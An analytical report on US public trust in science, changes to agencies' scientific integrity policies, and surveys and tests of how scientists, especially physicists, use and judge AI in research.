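When discouraged researchers stop submitting proposals, an agency's success rate can make it look more generous than it is. If NSF receives 1,000 proposals and funds 250, its success rate is 25%. If researchers submit only 600 the next year and NSF funds 150, the rate is still 25%, although NSF funds 100 fewer projects. Anyone who uses success rates to judge the health of a field also needs the number of applications.

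Some researchers don't know that they lost a grant because of federal policy. According to Widder, NSF told programme officers in an internal 2026 memo to withdraw award recommendations that were already in the queue, and instructed them, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (the principal investigators who had applied). A physicist whose recommendation was withdrawn had come very close to getting a grant, but would have had no reason to report the loss to AIP.

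## Polls of the public on trust in science

Americans trusted scientists about as much in late 2025 as they had a year earlier, before most of the policy changes that AIP asked about. Confidence fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and has recovered only a little since, so it remains below its 2019 level. In the AIP survey, 61% of respondents chose public trust as an issue, making it the second most chosen, but AIP did not ask whether they thought trust was rising or falling.

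*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, provides the best evidence on public trust in scientists. Pew surveyed 5,111 US adults from 20 to 26 October 2025. Of these, 28% had "a great deal" of confidence that scientists would serve the public's interests and 49% had "a fair amount", a total of 77%.

### Confidence in scientists since 2019

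Pew has asked the same question for years, so its results can show change over time. The table gives the share of respondents with at least a fair amount of confidence. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| Date | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 63% | 90% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
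| October 2024 | 76% | 66% | 88% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% |

Nearly all of the lasting decline was among Republicans, whose confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. Democrats' confidence is almost back to where it started. The gap between the parties has grown from six points at the beginning of the pandemic to 25 now. Between January 2019 and October 2025, the share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence fell from 27% to 13%, while the Democratic share rose from 43% to 44%.

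The one-point rise between 2024 and 2025 is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The margin of error for the 2025 poll is 1.7 points, and if the 2024 poll was about as precise, the true change is between a fall of 1.5 points and a rise of 3.5. The results are consistent with a slight loss of trust in the administration's first nine months, but not with a large one.

Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which makes its sample much better than AIP's for generalising. Of the panel members invited to this survey, 87% completed it, but the response rate is 3% when people who never joined the panel or later left it are included. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party, 2024 vote and other characteristics. Weighting can't fully correct for people who ignore surveys because they distrust institutions, so the true level of confidence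 may be below 77%. The trend is more reliable, provided that this bias has stayed roughly constant.

The public also has more confidence in scientists than in most other groups. Confidence in the military is about the same, at 75%, followed by police officers and school principals (both 70%), religious leaders (57%), journalists (47%), business leaders (37%) and elected officials (27%). Confidence in all eight groups fell between 2020 and 2023, so some of the decline for scientists during the pandemic was probably part of a wider loss of confidence rather than a response to anything scientists did.

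Opinion of science itself has followed a similar path. In 2019, 73% of adults said science had had a mostly positive effect on society. The figure fell to 57% in 2023 and rose to 61% in 2025. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 82% gave the positive answer, compared with 46% of those who went no further than high school.

### Public support for research funding

Some people who distrust scientists still support paying for their work. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that 84% of adults, including 76% of Republicans, consider government investment in scientific research worthwhile. Since only 65% of Republicans have confidence in scientists, at least 11% of Republicans must support the investment despite having little confidence in scientists. Support has risen by six points since 2023, mainly because of Republicans, even though the president asked Congress for very large cuts in May 2025.

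This support is weaker than it looks. Pew also asked whether government money is essential for scientific progress or whether private investment would produce enough progress without it. Private investment would be enough, according to 54% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats. A Republican voter can therefore consider NSF worthwhile and have little concern about a cut to its budget. Pew did not ask people to weigh research against tax cuts or health care, as Congress must.

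The parties disagree most about how American science is doing. The share of Democrats who say the US is losing ground to other countries rose from 37% in 2023 to 65% in 2025, while the Republican share fell from 44% to 32%. Democrats may be reacting to the cuts, but one would also expect a change of president to make Democrats more pessimistic and Republicans more optimistic. Confidence in scientists changed far less over those two years, which suggests it is a more stable attitude.

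### Polls from 2026

Newer polls also show no collapse of trust in scientists. Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, reports that confidence in scientists rose from 78% in January 2025 to 83% in January 2026, a period that covers almost exactly the administration's first year.

In early May 2026, 68% of 1,000 adults agreed at least somewhat with the statement "I trust science and scientists", according to Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026). That is nine points below the figure from Pew's October survey, but the polls' wording differs too much to measure a change between October and May. Verasight offered a neutral answer, which 19% chose, and Pew did not. Among those who took a side in Verasight's survey, 84% agreed.

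The United States may be doing better than most countries on trust in science. In an October 2026 newsletter article, *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, Salisbury describes a survey of more than 140,000 people and calls the US "a surprising outlier" from the global decline.

Trust in federal health agencies has fallen, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) surveyed 1,650 adults in February 2026. According to a summary by the Partnership to End Addiction (2026), trust in NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration was 74–76% in 2024, 67% in 2025 and 60–62% in 2026.

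The same survey suggests that people blame the leaders of the CDC, NIH and FDA rather than their scientists. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports that 67% had confidence in the agencies' career scientists but only 43% in their leaders. In a separate poll by Harvard University and the de Beaumont Foundation, 12% said they trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal", according to Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds*.

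None of these figures covers NSF, NASA or DOE, the agencies that matter most to physicists and astronomers. The health agencies have been at the centre of a public dispute over vaccines that the others have mostly avoided, so trust in NASA may not have dropped by a similar amount.

### What scientists believe about the public

In the SciOPS survey of academic scientists, 84% said that policy changes since January 2025 had decreased public trust in science. Polls of the public show no such decrease in trust in scientists. The scientists may be wrong, but there are several ways both results could be accurate.

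SciOPS asked about the effect of policy, which can differ from the overall trend. Suppose confidence would have risen by three points in 2025 as memories of the pandemic faded, but the administration's attacks on research lowered it by two. Pew would record a one-point rise, and the scientists would still be right that policy had reduced trust. No poll of the public can test this directly, because nobody can observe what opinion would have been under a different government.

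The scientists could also have been thinking of trust in institutions. Someone who had read about the CDC could reasonably say that trust had fallen, and many fields in the SciOPS sample are closer to public health than to physics. "Public trust in science" can mean trust in scientists, agencies, vaccines or the scientific method, and neither SciOPS nor AIP required respondents to say which they meant.

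A third possibility is that scientists judge the public by the behaviour of its government. They may conclude that voters have turned against science when officials terminate grants and call research wasteful. Pew's results don't support that conclusion, since most Republicans still have confidence in scientists and three-quarters consider government research worthwhile. Research funding is probably not among voters' main reasons for choosing a president.

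Scientists have been hearing for years that the public is losing faith in them. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this "a rhetoric of science in crisis" in *The surprising truth about trust in science*. She traces it to the 2010s, when scientists and journalists realised that researchers could not reproduce many results in biomedicine and psychology. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, says in the same article that scientists are "still regarded as quite trustworthy", but calls this the "glass half-full" version.

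Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, the head of NIH, have cited mistrust of science as one reason for dismissing staff and changing health policy, Scientific American reports. Kennedy's department responded to the Annenberg poll by saying that he was "brought in to restore credibility", but only 38% of the public in that poll had confidence in him.

A physicist who ticked "public trust" in AIP's survey might think that trust is falling, that it is stable but too low among Republicans, that it is high but easily lost, or none of these. We can therefore conclude from the 61% that physical scientists care about public trust, but we need polls like Pew's to find out what is happening to it.

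### How the public sees AI scientists

People view AI scientists more negatively than other scientists, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. It compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general among a national panel of US adults, recruited by random sampling and surveyed between 2023 and 2025.

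Instead of a single question about trust, the study used five measures:

- credibility, or whether people find the scientists believable
- prudence, which includes whether their work has unintended consequences
- unbiasedness
- self-correction, or whether they find and fix their mistakes
- benefit, or whether their work does people good.

The public rated AI scientists worst on the five measures combined, and the difference came from one part of the prudence measure, the perception that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Someone can consider AI researchers competent and honest and still think they can't foresee the effects of what they release. Better communication of results would do little to reassure such a person, who would want evidence that developers can anticipate and control the consequences.

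The lowest score of the three groups is not necessarily low in absolute terms. Opinion may also have changed since 2025, given how quickly AI has advanced.

Respondents' ideology and the media they followed predicted their views of climate scientists, and of scientists in general, much better than their views of AI scientists. Ideology and the five measures together also predicted support for federal funding of climate science, and of science in general, better than support for funding AI.

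This could be good or bad for physicists who use AI. They are not AI scientists in the sense the study meant, and people may not blame an astronomer who uses AI to classify galaxies for the technology's side effects. But if unease about AI spread to the sciences that rely on it, it could reach Democrats, whose confidence in scientists has held up best, as well as Republicans.

### Political interference and scientific integrity policies

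NSF and the Department of Commerce removed passages on political interference from their scientific integrity policies in 2026. The deletions matter to physical scientists because of NSF's involvement and because Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). They do not measure public trust, and few people outside the agencies will have heard of these policies.

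Commerce's revision took effect on 19 August. The previous version, from January 2025, promised that scientific findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", and prohibited interference in data collection and analysis without scientific justification. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* found that the revision removed both passages, along with a line naming protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of scientific integrity. Commerce did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

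NSF followed on 1 September. Its 2024 policy had begun with a promise to "prohibit political interference or inappropriate influence on scientific activities", as shown in an image of the document accompanying McKenzie (2026), *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*.

Both bodies cite Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which President Trump issued in May 2025. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, the order required agencies to return to the integrity policies they had before his first term ended, and then revise them to fit the new standard. E&E News' *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had already revoked its January 2025 policy in response to the order and reinstated one from 2012.

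The order explains why the agencies rewrote their policies, but not why they removed these particular words. A ban on political interference is consistent with all nine principles listed in NSF's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2025), which include reproducibility, openness about error, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest.

The American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026) offers another explanation, that NSF was aligning its guidelines with OMB's proposed grants rule. This seems less likely, because the integrity policy governs NSF's own staff and reviewers, while the OMB rule is about grants. Commerce also made a similar deletion and cited only the executive order and the White House guidance on it. NSF had a separate plan to align its grantmaking with OMB's proposal,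 but had put it on hold by mid-November, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

NSF has kept some protections despite the deletion. It still describes "protection from inappropriate influence" as a hallmark of integrity on its website. Its *Policies and Procedures* still defines such influence as an attempt to alter, delay or suppress scientific work without a reasonable scientific justification, or by misusing one's authority. NSF's inspector general, an internal watchdog, gets the first chance to investigate every complaint and oversees those about the agency's leaders.

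The Department of Commerce has weaker safeguards. Its *Scientific Integrity* (2026) requires a bureau without its own procedure to send complaints to an integrity officer chosen by the secretary. That officer decides whether to investigate, picks the five employees who do so and makes the final ruling. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that this leaves "room for interference".

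The Commerce policy still prohibits fabricating or falsifying data, so an official who changed a temperature record for political reasons would violate it. Delay is now harder to challenge. A NOAA scientist whose report was held back until after an election could once cite a sentence forbidding that, but she would now have to argue that the delay violated the general principles of "honesty, objectivity, and transparency".

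## Surveys of scientists about AI

AIP did not ask its respondents what they hoped for or feared from AI, but other surveys covered this. In a June 2026 poll by the journal *Nature*, 48% of scientists felt negative about AI. Five months later, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) reported in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But all three work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and they surveyed only people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. The two surveys also measured different things, since a scientist can expect faster discoveries and still dislike the technology.

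### Feelings about AI

Nature's poll on AI received answers from 1,907 scientists. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds* reports that 30% felt positive about AI in general and 22% felt neutral. Opinion was less negative about AI's current effect on research, which 31% considered harmful and 23% beneficial. Nearly half saw no clear effect either way or didn't know.

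Respondents were gloomiest about the risks of tools such as large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sixty-three per cent said the risks of using these tools to help analyse data and scientific literature outweighed any benefits. That is twice the share who thought AI was already harming science, so many must have been worried about future damage or about these uses in particular.

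"Super negative" is still an exaggeration. Fewer than half of the respondents felt negative about AI in general, and the percentages don't show how strongly they felt.

Many respondents still used AI for research: a quarter used it daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did. Almost 60% believed they would fall behind without it. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student in Australia who studies clinical prediction models, told Nature that researchers have to adopt some of these tools to keep up with others who use them.

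### How many scientists use AI

Nearly half of the 637 scientists in another 2026 survey used AI every day, almost twice the share in Nature's poll, and only 7% said they rarely or never used it. The survey is part of a study by Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined the survey with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

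Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, ran a much larger survey in March 2026 with Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science. It drew 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies. According to Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), nearly half of respondents often used AI to gather information and edit papers. They used it less for reviewing papers or deciding where to submit them. About 48% of researchers with under three years' experience often used AI for gathering information and editing, compared with 34% of those with 20 years or more.

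11% of Springer Nature's respondents said their institution paid for their main AI tool. Most used free versions or paid for a tool themselves, so some scientists may have been judging weaker tools than others were.

The best sample comes from Germany. In June 2024, two large research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their employees to take a survey (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025). *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* describes the 6,215 researchers who completed it as broadly representative of the two organisations. About 26% used AI at least daily and 22% never used it for work.

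Nature's respondents were probably warier of AI than most scientists, which makes its poll hard to compare with these figures. A direct comparison would mean that daily use did not change for two years while the share of scientists who avoided AI grew by half. That almost certainly did not happen, because the tools improved greatly over that period, and in surveys by the publisher Wiley the share of researchers using AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. The questions also differed, since the German survey covered any use at work and Nature asked about research.

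Wiley's results show how much such wording matters. Of the about 2,400 researchers it surveyed in 2025, 84% used AI in some way, but only 62% used it for research and publication tasks, according to the press release quoted in Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). A physicist who uses a chatbot only to plan a holiday or write a reference letter might count toward the first figure but not the second.

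Disclosures in journal articles would be a poor substitute for these surveys. Nearly half of authors do not disclose the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), on a survey by Oxford University Press. This is at least partly due to confusion. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 2,600 researchers surveyed thought it was generally unclear how to disclose AI use to a journal.

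AIP surveyed 2023–24 physics graduates the winter after they graduated, though AI has changed so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest. *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025) found that 40% of new PhDs with jobs routinely used AI tools at work, as did 23% of new bachelor's graduates. Both groups used them most often to write, debug or improve code. PhDs were also twice as likely as other graduates to develop AI models themselves. For example, one postdoc was building models to estimate the distances to galaxies.

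### Time saved and untested ideas

In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They said they put most of that time back into research. Nobody timed their work with and without AI to check these estimates.

Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking its results. In an interview for Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu said that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checks gains five and a quarter hours. The time needed for checking depends on the field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a protein in the laboratory to test a prediction about it.

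AI can therefore produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In the same survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that experiments or data collection were the main constraint for close to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents.

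A longer backlog might be good if the new ideas are better than the old ones, but they may only be easier to generate. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the ideas' quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A lack of money is another possible cause of the backlog. American scientists had grants terminated and NSF awards fell during those two years, and a materials scientist who can't pay for laboratory time will accumulate untested ideas with or without AI.

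The scientists in the OpenAI study reported larger gains. The study analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists, 251 of whom also answered questions. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu Yue, 2026), a China Science Daily article based on Nature's coverage, they estimated that without AI, research coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. About half expected AI to bring some discoveries forward by three to six years.

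Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted those gains, telling Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Even in this enthusiastic group, about 45% said that having to check or correct AI's answers limited its value.

The messages are more reliable than the estimates because they record what people did. More than two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, and more than a quarter used it to assess manuscripts. OpenAI sorted the messages automatically to protect privacy, so nobody read them to check the classification. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, feared that asking AI for ideas could lead scientists to crowd into the same popular topics.

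Codreanu and colleagues found some support for that fear. About half of their respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it made their field more ambitious and gave them more insights from other disciplines. These answers may be compatible, since a physicist might learn about a promising method from biology and then use it on the problem most likely to yield a quick paper.

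### Physicists' views

The Institute of Physics (IOP), the professional society for physics in the UK and Ireland, surveyed physicists about the benefits and risks of AI in September and October 2024 and published the results in 2025. Of the 700 people who completed the survey, 90% were IOP members, about 40% were academics and 30% worked in the private sector.

Three-quarters of respondents said AI offered potential benefits to physics research and innovation, and 69% said its use raised concerns. When IOP added people who thought AI *might* have benefits or risks, the figures rose to 97% and 90%. Respondents who used AI in their jobs were more likely to see benefits (83%), but the share with concerns hardly varied with expertise.

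The main concerns were inaccuracy, misuse and results that other researchers can't reproduce. In written comments, physicists also worried about the electricity AI uses and about losing their understanding of physics. One predicted "a generation of 'physicists' who don't know how to do real physics". Few were concerned about the power of large technology companies or about academics leaving for industry. IOP's respondents disagreed about regulation. One asked for "competent and flexible" rules and another wanted none.

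IOP defined AI so broadly that it included logistic regression (a standard statistical method) and other forms of machine learning that particle physicists have used for decades. This must have raised the share of respondents who had used AI (66%). It probably made opinions more favourable too, because a physicist who distrusts chatbots may think highly of an algorithm that picks out particle collisions.

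In August 2025, IOP Publishing, the institute's publishing company, asked the narrower question of how generative AI, which produces text and other content, would affect peer review. *Reviewers increasingly divided on the use of generative AI in peer review* (Holst, 2025) reports that 41% expected a positive effect and 37% a negative one, while 22% were neutral or unsure. A year earlier, 29% had been positive, 35% negative and 36% neutral or unsure.

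There is little evidence of a change, although Holst describes this as a growing divide. The company invited 30,570 people who had recently reviewed or co-written papers for its journals, and only 348 (1.1%) replied (IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025*, 2025). The 2024 sample was much larger and came from a different population, which IOP Publishing (2025) says makes direct comparison "tricky". The optimists' four-point lead in 2025 amounts to about 14 people. A third of respondents lived in India or China and only 24 in the United States, so the survey is also a weak guide to the views of AIP's mostly American respondents.

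### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Who ran it | People who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2026 | Science journal | 1,907 scientists | General feeling about AI | 48% negative, 30% positive |
| Springer Nature, 2026 | Publisher and two Chinese institutions | 10,480 researchers worldwide | Frequent use for gathering information and editing | Nearly 50% |
| Codreanu and colleagues, 2026 | Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech | 637 US and UK scientists | Time saved | Nearly 7 hours a week |
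| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI | 251 scientists with a ChatGPT plan | Effect on the rate of discovery | 98% expect an increase |
| IOP, 2024 | Physics society | 700 people, mostly members | Benefits and concerns for physics | 75% see benefits, 69% have concerns |
| IOP Publishing, 2025 | Journal publisher | 348 recent authors and reviewers | Effect on peer review | 41% positive, 37% negative |

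The choice of participants affects the OpenAI result most. People who apply for a research version of ChatGPT already think it might help them, so the 98% figure can't be used to estimate what other scientists expect. Codreanu and colleagues had a broader sample, but they recruited through online panels, which Hall notes may contain too many frequent AI users.

Modest differences in who takes part could account for the gap in daily use between that study and Nature's poll. If 35% of all scientists use AI every day, daily users would have to be about 1.6 times as likely as other scientists to take part to produce the 47% that Codreanu and colleagues found. To produce Nature's 25%, other scientists would have to be about 1.6 times as likely as daily users to respond. Both ratios are plausible for a survey about AI, because the subject attracts both enthusiasts and people who are fed up with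 it.

Several sponsors have money at stake. OpenAI and Google sell AI to scientists, and Springer Nature is developing AI tools for them. The IOP Publishing study's lead author suggested building AI into journals' peer-review systems. These interests probably influenced what the surveys asked. A company that sells AI has more reason to ask how many hours it saves than whether scientists resent having to use it.

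A survey's sponsor doesn't reliably predict its results. Google published findings about a growing backlog and time lost to checking, neither of which helps it sell Gemini. Springer Nature issued a positive press release about researchers' growing use of AI, but its journal Nature ran the most pessimistic poll. The two surveys were only about three months apart. The difference in questions explains this contrast better than the company's interests do, since the press release was mostly about use and Nature's poll was largely about feelings.

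Questions about use, time and feelings measure different things, so a high result on one doesn't imply a high result on the others. A chemist might use AI every day because her employer requires it, save no time because she has to correct the output, and feel hopeful because the tool has improved since last month. Her answers would raise the figure for use, lower the figure for time saved and add a positive response to Nature's poll.

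Physicists surveyed in 2024 and 2025 were also judging a much weaker technology than AIP's respondents were in summer 2026. In 2025, IOP Publishing wrote that LLMs available to consumers were "not capable of high-level logical reasoning", but AI has since proved difficult open theorems. Stronger AI could make scientists both more hopeful about its uses and more afraid of its effects.

### Using AI while objecting to it

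Nature's percentages show that some scientists have used AI despite thinking its risks outweigh its benefits. Of the respondents, 63% held that view and only 34% had never used AI, so at least 29% held it and had used AI. At least a fifth of respondents both held that view and believed they would fall behind without AI, because the percentages for the two beliefs add up to well over 100%. The percentages don't show whether any daily users held that view, since all of them could be among the 37% who did not.

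A scientist can rationally use AI every day and believe that it harms science. Suppose 100 laboratories compete for 20 grants and each submits one proposal, which has a 20% chance of success. AI then halves the time it takes to write a proposal, and every laboratory submits two. Each proposal now has a 10% chance, so the laboratories win no more grants than before and the reviewers have twice as much to read. A laboratory that gives up AI and goes back to one proposal will win half as many grants as its rivals on average, so its head could wish that nobody had AI and still have good reason to use it.

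People may also approve of one use of AI and object to another. In the IOP Publishing survey, 32% of respondents had used AI when reviewing papers, while 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to write a report on their paper. IOP Publishing suggests that researchers may be more comfortable using AI on other people's work than having others use it on theirs. That is probably true of some, but the two groups add up to only 89% of respondents, so they might not overlap at all. Most of those who had used AI had also done something milder than having it write a report. The most common use was to improve the grammar and flow of a review, and only 2% of respondents had uploaded a whole manuscript and asked AI to review it.

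Mixed views were common in both groups. At least 44% of IOP's respondents answered "yes" to both benefits and concerns, since the two "yes" shares, 75% and 69%, add up to 144%. Counting "might" as well raises the minimum overlap to 87%. This makes it less surprising that 83% of the US residents who answered AIP's follow-up question chose "both", although that question had a narrower base than IOP's.

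In AIP's US follow-up, 12% of respondents called AI purely detrimental, while 48% of respondents to Nature's poll felt negative about it. These results don't conflict, because AIP's "both" answer covers slight and serious worries alike, so it can include people from every group in Nature's poll.

AIP's question also covered more than science, because it asked whether AI was good or bad for "our future". A physicist could answer "both" because AI speeds up her simulations but might put her children out of work. IOP asked only about AI in physics research and innovation, and one respondent still had "strong reservations" alongside "much potential benefit". That physicist feared losing certainty and repeatable results, without which "we don't have 'science' anymore".

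## Experiments and cases of AI in physics research

Surveys show what scientists think of AI, but finding out how good it is at research requires giving it a research task and judging the result. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, where scientists rated hypotheses that AI had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Their study left out physics, where the evidence comes from tests of calculation and individual cases.

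### Hypotheses from 26 models

Bao and colleagues used a language model to extract the central puzzle, factual background and authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked for new hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

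Each author who took part received five AI hypotheses about their own paper and rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. Authors know their own puzzles well, so they are well placed to judge an idea's feasibility. But they knew that the ideas came from AI, and they were more willing to pursue those that resembled their own work. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI ideas, even when they rated them as highly as others did.

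The clearest result was that every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect, much less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, no model did. Some authors may have had unpublished results that pointed towards no effect, which the models lacked. Still, the gap remained when the models received more of the paper or could search the web.

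Physicists need null hypotheses too. The Mu2e experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, will look for muons that turn into electrons. Finding none would still rule out some theories.

The chat models tended to converge on similar ideas, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors', so later models may do well on variety. The shortage of nulls could be harder to fix because all 26 models had it. Bao and colleagues suspect it comes partly from training data, since scientists seldom publish null results, but they have not proved this. A stronger model might overcome the shortage.

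AI was also a poor judge of ideas. When Bao and colleagues asked LLMs to rate hypotheses, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. For novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average of 6.67 out of 9 to AI's hypotheses and 4.36 to the authors' own. That model dates from 2025, and physicists now use much stronger ones.

These figures don't apply directly to physics. Bao and colleagues excluded arXiv, the server where most physicists post their preprints, partly because the models might have memorised its papers.

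### Fifty unpublished calculations

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked other physicists for unpublished results so that AI models could not answer from memory. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that each of the 50 resulting problems would take a top researcher about a day. In September 2026 Raju said that leading models could solve about 60% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90%, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

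Raju's team gave Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. In most cases it found an error in the human solution instead, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. The team looked for errors only where Astra had lost marks, so corrections could only raise its score. Astra and a physicist could have made the same mistake on the other problems, but this is unlikely to have happened often.

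Older physics tests had also made AI look weaker than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on one set of research-level challenges. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes how Yale physicists re-graded leading tests, found serious faults in them and concluded that the best models were close to the maximum score.

Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with the weaknesses that Bao and colleagues found. Raju's problems each had a clear question and a known answer, whereas a physicist starting a project has to decide what to ask. Sous writes that models still "drift" during a research project, forget what they have established and struggle to identify the next useful step.

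### What physicists said in spring 2026

Some physicists were already saving a lot of time by coding with AI before AIP sent out its survey. At the Global Physics Summit, Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech, said that with a chatbot, coding that would otherwise take four or five hours could take only 10 to 15 minutes. APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) includes his account and reports that four of the attendees interviewed regularly used generative AI to write code.

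In Chakraborty's example, AI made one task 16 to 30 times as fast, but it would speed up a whole project much less. Suppose a project takes 400 hours, 100 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, the project still takes 305 hours, about 24% less. Time spent checking the code would reduce the saving further.

Other attendees discussed a different kind of AI. Simona Mei, an astronomer at Université Paris Cité, uses neural networks to find faint objects in images of the sky, and presented results in which AI cut contamination from image artefacts by 70%. Tools like hers are much less controversial than chatbots, but an AIP respondent who ticked "artificial intelligence" could have meant either.

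Mei also worried that AI's tendency to favor consensus could hamper originality, because few people may have written down the information that solves a problem. Physics World reported that Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, told physicists that they do their best work when they don't give the consensus answer, and that LLMs can't do this.

A result from February 2026 counts against the strongest version of that claim. Many physicists had assumed that a certain interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, could not occur. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) describes a formula that an AI proposed for cases in which it does. People had chosen the problem, however, and Anthropic (2026), an AI company that competes with OpenAI, described the pattern in that case as "humans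 identify the problem, models simplify and generalize".

This division of labour fits what Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, told the summit. He said that AI had not yet mastered choosing problems, and that once someone states a problem clearly, "the solution will be almost automatic". Ginsberg disagreed with him about how quickly AI was encroaching on physics, but also thought asking questions was still a human job.

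### Sarah Demers and the APS policy statement

Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, is leading work on an AI policy statement for APS. APS expects to publish it around spring 2027, according to *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, a September 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine.

Demers has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. She objects to AI companies training their models on other people's writing without proper credit. But she also works on Mu2e, and she calls AI help with adjusting the experiment's many settings "a godsend". Her group has money from the Genesis Mission to try using AI agents for this.

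She also thinks LLMs could help prepare data. A new undergraduate in her group might once have spent five months on code and data access before making a meaningful plot, and AI could leave more of that time for physics. She is more worried about inexperienced researchers who use an LLM to develop their ideas, because they may not notice its mistakes. Her account of chatbots is second-hand, but as a department head and adviser she hears from many people who use them.

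Demers finds that physicists agree most widely that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents. They disagree about how well authors must also understand the model they used. Even the agreed principle is hard to apply when AI produces more than a person can readily check, such as that autumn's 1,147-page proof.

### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the original theory in 1954, and theories of this type now describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use these theories constantly, but 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains that physicists had relied on well-tested approximations without a proof that the exact theory made mathematical sense.

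Physicists already had very good approximations to Yang–Mills theory, and OpenAI's model proved that an exact theory exists behind them. This is roughly like proving that 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 approach an exact number, the square root of two, which a carpenter can use those decimals without knowing. The proof covers the "pure" theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but not matter particles such as quarks.

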